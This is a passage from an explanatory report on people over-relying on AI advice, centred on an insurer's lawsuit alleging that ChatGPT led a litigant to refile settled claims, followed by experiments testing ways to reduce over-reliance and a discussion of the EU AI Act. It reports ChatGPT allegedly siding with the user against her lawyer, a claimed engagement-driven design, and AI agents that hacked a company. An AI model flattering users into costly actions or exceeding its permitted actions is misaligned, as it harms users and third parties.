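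Any of these could end a claim without a ruling on what ChatGPT is or whether it misled anyone. A dismissal would therefore be weak evidence of whether the advice did harm.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to have it both ways, since it also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions can be reconciled, because a book of legal forms has no intentions either and is still useful to people without lawyers. But the comparison fails because a form book, unlike ChatGPT, can't read a letter from the user's lawyer and evaluate it.

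Nippon replied in July that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. In August it asked to file a further brief, according to Mealey's *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (2026). OpenAI had described a swarm of AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal, and Nippon argues that this contradicts the picture of ChatGPT as a mere word predictor. The comment is weak evidence about Dela Torre, because agents that pursue a goal over many steps may behave quite differently from a chatbot answering a question about a letter in January 2025.

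By July the judge had put the motion to dismiss on hold while the court considered whether to reassign the case as related to Dela Torre's own lawsuits. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish wrote about it.

### Who should answer for the third party's loss

Kahana thinks Nippon has chosen the wrong legal theory and that this is a product liability case. A product has a design defect if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. OpenAI had advertised that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam, so it could foresee that people would use ChatGPT in legal disputes. Under the alternative design, ChatGPT would not draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation, would keep a record of its reasoning on legal questions, and would tell users what information it lacks about their court and case.

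Under this theory, a court doesn't have to decide whether a machine can practise law or intend anything, and it can judge the design once instead of judging every conversation separately. A manufacturer also can't usually escape liability for a dangerous design with a disclaimer, which matters because OpenAI tells users in its terms not to substitute ChatGPT's output for professional advice. Kahana acknowledges that no court has yet applied the theory to generative AI in this kind of case.

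A ban on legal conclusions fits the alleged facts less neatly than Kahana suggests. In Kahana's account, ChatGPT crossed the line when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. The complaint instead alleges that ChatGPT criticised how the letter treated her feelings. That isn't a legal conclusion, so the ban might have allowed the reply, though it would have stopped ChatGPT from drafting the motions. Kahana also writes that ChatGPT had no information that the case was closed when it drafted them, but Nippon alleges that Dela Torre had told it.

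A chatbot that refused to discuss a user's case would also harm people whose lawyers are wrong or who can't afford a lawyer. According to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeal courts in 2025, and some of them have good claims. A chatbot that instead explained why the lawyer might be right and suggested asking a second one would avoid much of that harm, but it would also have done less to stop someone as determined as Dela Torre.

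The argument for holding users responsible starts with their choice to file. OpenAI told the court that whether Dela Torre made appropriate arguments "is a question of her actions". Courts already hold people who represent themselves to the same rules as lawyers. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to punish a litigant it suspected of citing AI-invented cases, but it wrote that such litigants should still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. Pierga describes other courts that imposed penalties of $2,900 and $10,000.

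This argument is much stronger for what Dela Torre did after 13 February 2025 than for what she did before. In January, she was a layperson with two conflicting opinions. After the ruling, she had the answer from the only authority that could give it. Judged by what a person could have known, her decision to bring the same claims against Nippon again is hard to excuse.

But blaming the user may leave the third party with the loss. A $10,000 penalty is about 3% of what Nippon says it spent, and a claimant who says she is impoverished may be unable to pay even that. It is also hard for the user to notice an invented case, while the developer can change the product for everyone. These are reasons to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented each part of the harm. OpenAI could have prevented the false citation more easily than Dela Torre, but only she could decide to name Nippon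 in a new lawsuit after losing the first.

The same question arises where no expert is involved. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find that defence harder to use against Nippon, because Dela Torre allegedly told ChatGPT about the settlement and her plan to undo it. Nippon would still need the court to accept that a developer counts as knowing what users type into its chatbot.

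### Whether trust in ChatGPT explains what happened

The complaint supports other explanations of the case at least as well as it supports excessive trust in AI.

Dela Torre said in a letter of 3 January that she wanted to undo the settlement, before the first mention of ChatGPT in the case. The lawyer refused four days later. In Lyvers's loan experiments, the experimenter assigned people an inclination, and they were about 20 percentage points less likely to follow the more accurate adviser when it contradicted that inclination. Dela Torre's inclination was her own, and it concerned her income and health.

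Her question was also leading. She asked whether she was being gaslighted, not whether a court can reopen a case dismissed with prejudice. Her wording encouraged an answer about the letter's tone, and a lawyer's short refusal can easily seem dismissive even when it is correct. ChatGPT could have agreed with her about the tone and still told her, if asked, that the lawyer was right about the law.

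The AI agreed with her in its reply. Mizrak and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept an AI's advice when it called their own choice understandable before contradicting them. An AI that sympathises with users and takes their side gives them even less reason to resist. Nippon attributes the AI's agreeing reply to a design meant to keep people talking, but has yet to prove it.

Low trust in the lawyer may have mattered more than high trust in ChatGPT. She already suspected that the settlement rested on errors, which would have given her little reason to accept the lawyer's word that nothing could be done. Similarly, in Pal and colleagues' study of conflicting stock tips, people's attitudes to the human experts predicted their preferences better than their attitudes to the algorithm did.

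The most direct evidence of her trust in ChatGPT is a court filing in which she calls it "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like [her]". Nippon presents this as an admission, but it also alleges that ChatGPT drafted her filings in both lawsuits. If it did, ChatGPT may have written this description of itself.

It is doubtful that a "no" from ChatGPT would have stopped Dela Torre, since she went on after her lawyer and then a federal court had told her no. Nippon's own account of her motives also suggests this. To prove abuse of process, Nippon describes her as driven by anger and revenge, but its interference claim requires that ChatGPT induced her to act. Dela Torre, who isn't a party to the case, raised this objection in a notice to the court in July 2026. Both accounts can be true, since an angry person can still be talked into something, though she would have needed less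 persuading the angrier she was.

ChatGPT may have mattered more for drafting documents than for giving advice. Nippon alleges that a lay person with injured hands could never have produced so many documents without it, which is plausible whatever she thought of its advice. She could even have judged its accuracy correctly and still chosen to file. For example, if reopening the case would have been worth $100,000 to her and a motion cost her $100 in time and fees, filing would have been worthwhile for her at any chance of success above 0.1%. That calculation leaves out the thousands of dollars that Nippon had to spend on answering. If this is what happened, the harm arose because her decision ignored a third party's loss, and more accurate beliefs about ChatGPT would not have prevented it.

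The chat log would resolve part of this by showing what she asked, whether ChatGPT ever warned her that the lawyer was right, and whether she hesitated. It is unsettled whether such logs stay private. On 10 February 2026, one federal judge held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude had no legal protection from disclosure, and another held that a self-represented litigant's work with ChatGPT did. Kahana thinks the rulings are compatible, because the second litigant was acting as her own lawyer. Either way, checking a lawyer's letter with a chatbot carries a risk of disclosure that asking a second lawyer doesn't.

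### Medical cases

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court over medical advice from ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the advice was dangerous, inaccurate and often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs).

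In this case the injured person was the user, and he allegedly stayed away from doctors rather than rejecting a doctor's advice. This may be the more common danger, since a person who never sees a doctor has no second opinion to weigh against the chatbot's. But the chatbot's effect is harder to establish, because many people put off seeing a doctor without any encouragement. A court would have to decide what he would have done without ChatGPT. As with Dela Torre, trust in AI is only one possible reason for what he did. He was a pastor, so spiritual guidance may have appealed to him in a way that a plain list of symptoms would not.

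In the hospital case from Michigan Public's report, described earlier, however, the AI was right about why a patient was getting worse and the doctors were wrong. Ignoring the AI would have harmed the patient, who had no part in choosing between the two opinions.

These cases differ in two ways that matter when deciding whom to believe. The hospital's AI had the patient's records, whereas a chatbot usually has only what the user types. The doctors could also test the AI's suggestion before acting on it. A patient who gets a conflicting answer from a chatbot can similarly take it to a doctor and ask for a test, which is much less risky than staying at home.

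Following an AI's advice is most likely to harm someone other than the user when the user is a parent or carer. If a parent keeps a sick child at home on a chatbot's advice, the child bears the consequences, and the parent may be the only person who knows that a chatbot was involved.

### Why recorded cases cannot supply a rate of harm

The available figures on AI use don't show how often people disregard professional advice. Kalish cites two studies in which software flagged more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings as written by AI, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Such software makes mistakes, and many of these litigants never had a lawyer whose advice they could reject. The KFF poll on AI and health information, mentioned earlier, groups people who looked up a headache with people who went against their doctor's advice.

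A survey would have to ask respondents whether they had received advice from both an AI and a professional on the same question, whether the two disagreed, whose advice they followed, and what happened to everyone affected. Even then, respondents often wouldn't know whether they had chosen well. Someone who skipped an operation and feels fine can't tell whether it was unnecessary or skipping it will cause problems later.

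Lawsuits can't fill the gap because they are an unusual selection of cases. A dispute reaches court when the loss is large and someone can afford to sue. Nippon had lawyers, a closed file to compare with the new claims, and filings whose layout revealed the use of ChatGPT. A tenant or small business facing as many documents might have settled and never suspected a chatbot.

Successes appear in court records even less often. Suppose that 10,000 people follow a chatbot's advice over a professional's, and that the chatbot is right in 7,900 cases and wrong in 2,100. If 1% of the bad outcomes and 0.1% of the good ones become public, the public record will contain 21 failures and about 8 successes. A reader would conclude that the chatbot was wrong 73% of the time, when the true figure is 21%. If the press preferred stories about patients saved by AI, and the two percentages were reversed, the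 record would contain about 2 failures and 79 successes, and the chatbot would appear to be wrong less than 3% of the time.

The record also omits people who were harmed by following a professional's mistaken advice when the chatbot was right. They may never learn of the mistake, and a third party who suffers from it has no reason to mention AI. Without those cases, even a complete list of the harm done by following chatbots couldn't show whether ignoring them would have caused less harm.

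## Does correcting trust reduce over-reliance?

If people follow wrong AI advice because they trust the AI too much, lowering their trust should protect them and anyone else their decisions affect. But people who trust an AI less also tend to reject more of its correct advice, as the dermatologists did in the study by Küper and colleagues. To judge an intervention, researchers therefore need to count both the errors it prevents when the AI is wrong and the errors it causes when the AI is right.

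Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong in a share *w* of them. An intervention makes people less likely to follow its wrong advice by *g* percentage points, and less likely to follow its right advice by *l* points. It reduces the total number of errors only if:

*w* × *g* > (1 − *w*) × *l*

An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four pieces of right advice for every wrong one, so *g* has to be more than four times as large as *l*. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as large. So the more accurate the AI is, the harder it is to justify general caution, unless following wrong advice does much more harm, for instance to a third party, than rejecting right advice.

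### Telling people to be sceptical

The most direct remedy for over-reliance is a warning. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, on a later day, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first and last thirds of the session, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% in the middle third.

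All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. One group also read that some errors might be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the others. The same text told them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group followed wrong advice 44.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% in the other group, and right advice 85.1% of the time, compared with 85.9%. The table applies these rates to 100 decisions in which the AI is right 80 times, close to its average in the experiment.

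| Errors in 100 decisions | Without the warning | With the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice (20 cases) | 9.2 | 8.8 | −0.4 |
| Rejecting right advice (80 cases) | 11.3 | 11.9 | +0.6 |
| Total | 20.5 | 20.7 | +0.2 |

The net loss is too small to take seriously, and a statistical test suggested that the two groups followed advice equally often. At these rates, the warning's benefits and harms would cancel out if the AI were right about 71% of the time. In a more detailed analysis, people who received the warning benefited slightly less from correct advice and were not clearly better protected from wrong advice.

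This is weak evidence about distrust itself, because the warning barely changed how much people trusted the AI. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the session, and the two groups did not reliably differ. Participants who trusted the AI more switched to its answers more often (a correlation of 0.43), gaining more when it was right and losing more when it was wrong. A treatment that lowered trust might therefore reduce switching to the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

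The experiment shows that asking people to be sceptical may not make them so. Peters and Scharlau see implications for chatbot disclaimers. Their warning was probably harder to ignore than a small-print disclaimer, because online participants had to summarise the instructions before starting.

### Delaying or withholding the advice

Another approach changes when people see the advice, without trying to change how much they trust it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using a task that border guards and shop staff perform when they check identity documents. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. At a real border, wrongly rejecting a traveller would harm that traveller, and accepting an impostor might harm the person whose passport is being used.

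In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice immediately in half of the trials and had to press a key to see it in the other half. When they had to request the advice, they did so only 26.5% of the time. Their odds of a correct decision were about 13% lower with advice on request than with automatic advice when the AI was right, and about 40% higher when it was wrong. The AI was right 12 times as often as it was wrong, so Kokje and colleagues had too few wrong predictions to establish the second difference reliably. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

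People also agreed with the advice more often when they had asked for it. Kokje and colleagues infer that they asked when they were unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a mistake. In a second experiment, participants always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces. Offering the score didn't help either. Those who asked for it tended to be sceptical already and went on to reject correct advice.

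The third experiment, with 86 participants, worked better, but in an unexpected way. In one condition, participants answered first, saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their answer, and could then change it. In another, participants saw the prediction immediately.

| Errors in 100 decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 2.1 | 2.8 |
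| AI right | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Kokje and colleagues tested a delay intended to reduce over-reliance. Participants did better with the delay when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. The difference in total errors with and without the delay was not statistically significant.

Kokje and colleagues also report that over-reliance fell from 2.1% of decisions to 0.9%. That comparison is misleading because the 2.1% includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI, while the 0.9% leaves out another 1.9% of decisions in which the participant's first answer was the same wrong answer as the AI's. These participants never saw the advice and had no chance to reconsider.

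### Requiring a first answer

In the third experiment, the requirement to answer first might have mattered more than the contradiction. Many researchers recommend this requirement to make people think for themselves. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested it without withholding any advice. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used the records of 15 students to predict who would graduate and who might drop out and need extra help. An AI also predicted each student's outcome and was right about 11 of the 15. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others had to answer first.

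Answering before seeing the AI's prediction increased over-reliance. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 58% higher, so if 40% of people would accept one shown immediately, about 51% would accept it after answering first. Spillner and colleagues don't report a separate effect for correct predictions. Agreement with the AI across all 15 cases rose only slightly (p = .06), so any gain from accepting more correct predictions was probably small.

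This result contrasts with a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which having people answer first reduced over-reliance compared with showing them the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately. The new result rests on four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, and something about those students' records may have made the AI's mistakes unusually persuasive. Such a mistake would harm a struggling student who got no support, or others if the office spent its resources on students who didn't need them.

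Trust doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the order of the steps had no overall effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI. Among participants who saw explanations, those who answered first reported more trust than those who didn't (3.34 against 3.09 on a 5-point scale). The explanations affected trust in some conditions but had no significant effect on over-reliance.

If the result holds up, asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may also increase over-reliance in other experiments. People who go straight to a chatbot might then over-rely on it less than participants in laboratory experiments do.

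### Explaining the recommendation

Explanations are supposed to avoid the trade-off by helping people tell good advice from bad. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested them in a hiring task where mistakes would harm job applicants. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each reviewed 16 two-page CVs, half of them from suitable candidates. The participants who received advice got correct advice 75% of the time.

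Compared with working without advice, right advice raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 9 to 12. The two nearly cancelled out, because right advice was three times as common. Experience offered little protection. Human resources employees judged 68.2% of candidates correctly without advice, 71.4% with right advice and 55.9% with wrong advice. (These figures combine advice labelled as an AI's with identical advice labelled as a colleague's.)

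Three of the experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation. In the first two, the AI highlighted the words in the CV that had most influenced its verdict. Participants had 60 seconds per CV in one and, because some had complained of being rushed, unlimited time in the other. In the third, coloured bars showed how fully the candidate met each criterion. This should have made some errors easy to catch, because if the AI rejected a candidate whose bars were all green, its verdict contradicted its explanation.

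Cecil and colleagues' statistical models give a rough estimate of how explanations changed the number of errors in 100 decisions, 25 of which came with wrong advice.

| Explanation | AI wrong (25 cases) | AI right (75 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, 60 seconds | −1.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Highlighted words, no time limit | +1.7 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Bars for each criterion | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

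(The totals may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

None of these effects was statistically significant. The totals all suggest a small benefit, so explanations may be worth having, but they did not consistently help people notice wrong advice. Without a time limit, the estimate for wrong advice was in the opposite direction. The bars also made participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, which could make a recruiter less likely to reconsider a rejected applicant.

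Participants who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as those who followed correct advice rated theirs. They apparently didn't know the advice was wrong, so a general reminder that the AI makes mistakes would have done little to help them recognize bad advice.

The newest experiment, by Spillner and colleagues in March 2026, had a similar result. Their explanations listed the three facts about a student that best supported the AI's prediction, and these had no significant effect on over-reliance, whichever workflow participants used. The explanations probably did little to expose errors, because they left out the reasons against the prediction. When users' trust was high, Srinivasan and Thomason's AI gave a reason it might be wrong, which did reduce over-reliance at those moments.

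Spillner and colleagues also point out that they simulated the AI, so its explanations couldn't reveal any systematic weakness in a real model. Neither team tested a chatbot that users could question about its reasoning.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Unlike a warning, an accuracy figure can raise trust in a good AI as well as lower trust in a bad one. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to any of them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Half of the 545 participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

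| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in correct answers, hidden | Change in correct answers, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the accuracy was hidden, participants expected the AI to be right about three times out of five, whatever its real quality. That was accurate for the best AI and much too high for the worst. Disclosure made participants switch less often to the two poorer AIs' guesses and did not significantly change how often they switched to the best AI's, as a correction of trust should. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't separate the results by whether the AI's guess was right or wrong, but the changes in participants' correct answers include both the gains and the losses from switching.

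The benefit for accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. Among people with the worst AI, those who didn't know its accuracy went from about 31% of answers right to 26%, while those who knew it stayed at about 25%. The informed group may have lost less partly because it had fewer right answers to lose. People also still switched in 14% of cases after learning that the AI was right only once in five, which is worse than guessing at random.

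People often have to choose which of several AI systems to consult. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and poor ones about 15%. Participants saw the systems' names alone, with accuracy scores, or with accuracy scores and a rating of their training data.

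All the good systems had high accuracy scores, but so did a third of the poor ones, just as a real system can do well on a benchmark and fail on a user's own problem. Erlei and colleagues assumed that participants would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table compares this with the accuracy someone could expect from picking any system at random and from picking at random among those with high scores.

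| Poor systems out of ten | Random choice | Random choice among high scores | Extra correct answers per 100 decisions when scores were shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 12 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 3 (not significant) |

The last column comes from participants' earnings. With six poor systems, participants could expect to do better by handing over decisions than by deciding alone, but only if they used the scores. With nine poor systems, they should have handed over no decisions, even with the scores. Yet participants who saw no scores or only accuracy scores still handed over about a third of their decisions.

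Showing the scores changed which systems people chose but had no detectable effect on how often they used one. A third set of participants received full information when nine of the ten systems were poor. They could always identify the system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated just 57.7% of decisions and lost about five correct answers out of 30 as a result. They still did far better than participants with no information, and their remaining mistake was mostly under-reliance. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust as reasons, but their experiment could not separate them.

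Disclosing an AI's accuracy also helps only if the figure is true. Kokje and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, participants followed a face-matching AI more when they read that it was highly accurate and less when they read that it wasn't, although its real accuracy never changed. A company could therefore increase over-reliance by publishing an inflated figure.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

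Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it to organisations in a form that lets their overseers stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

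The duty does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. That part will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

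The experiments give little reason to think that awareness will be enough. Peters and Scharlau came closest to testing this, and their warning didn't reduce errors. It told people about the AI's mistakes but not about their own tendency to defer, so a better warning might do more. But the physicians in the trial that NEJM Clinician described had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong suggestions still impaired their reasoning. Payment and feedback reduced deference in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but they changed people's incentives and experience as well as what they knew.

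*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness duty would be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Spillner and colleagues' study illustrates the point about design, because changing the order of two steps changed how often participants accepted the mistakes of the same AI on the same cases. The organisation that uses a system may well decide that order, and a provider's warning wouldn't change it.

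Another part of Article 14 looks more promising. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", which could include its accuracy on the kinds of cases they handle. Experiments by Bhattacharya and colleagues and by Erlei and colleagues support disclosing this, at least to lay people. Overseers would still have to work out which individual outputs were wrong, because an accuracy figure doesn't show that.

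### When the alternative is an expert

Human overseers usually compare the AI's output with their own judgement, so the experiments fit their situation reasonably well, but they fit less well for a patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree. Peters and Scharlau, Kokje and colleagues, Spillner and colleagues, and Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their interventions only against the participant's own judgement. Erlei and colleagues added a choice among AI systems, but no human adviser. Cecil and colleagues included a human colleague in two experiments, but no participant received advice from both the colleague and the AI, and they provided explanations only in other experiments without a human adviser.

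Of these remedies, only accuracy figures have been tested in cases where an AI and a human expert disagree, in Lyvers's loan experiments. The figures moved people towards whichever adviser had the better record, but the loans had no correct answers, so the experiments could not measure whether over-reliance fell.

A warning might have more effect when the AI and an expert disagree, because someone who doubts the AI can follow the expert instead of guessing. Whether that would help depends on which adviser is more accurate. Suppose a warning persuades 10 in every 100 people to switch from the AI's advice to the expert's, regardless of who is right in their particular case. If the AI is right in 79% of disagreements, as in the earlier example of a 90% accurate AI and a 70% accurate expert, the warning would prevent about 2 errors and cause about 8. If the accuracies were reversed, it would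 prevent about 8 and cause about 2.
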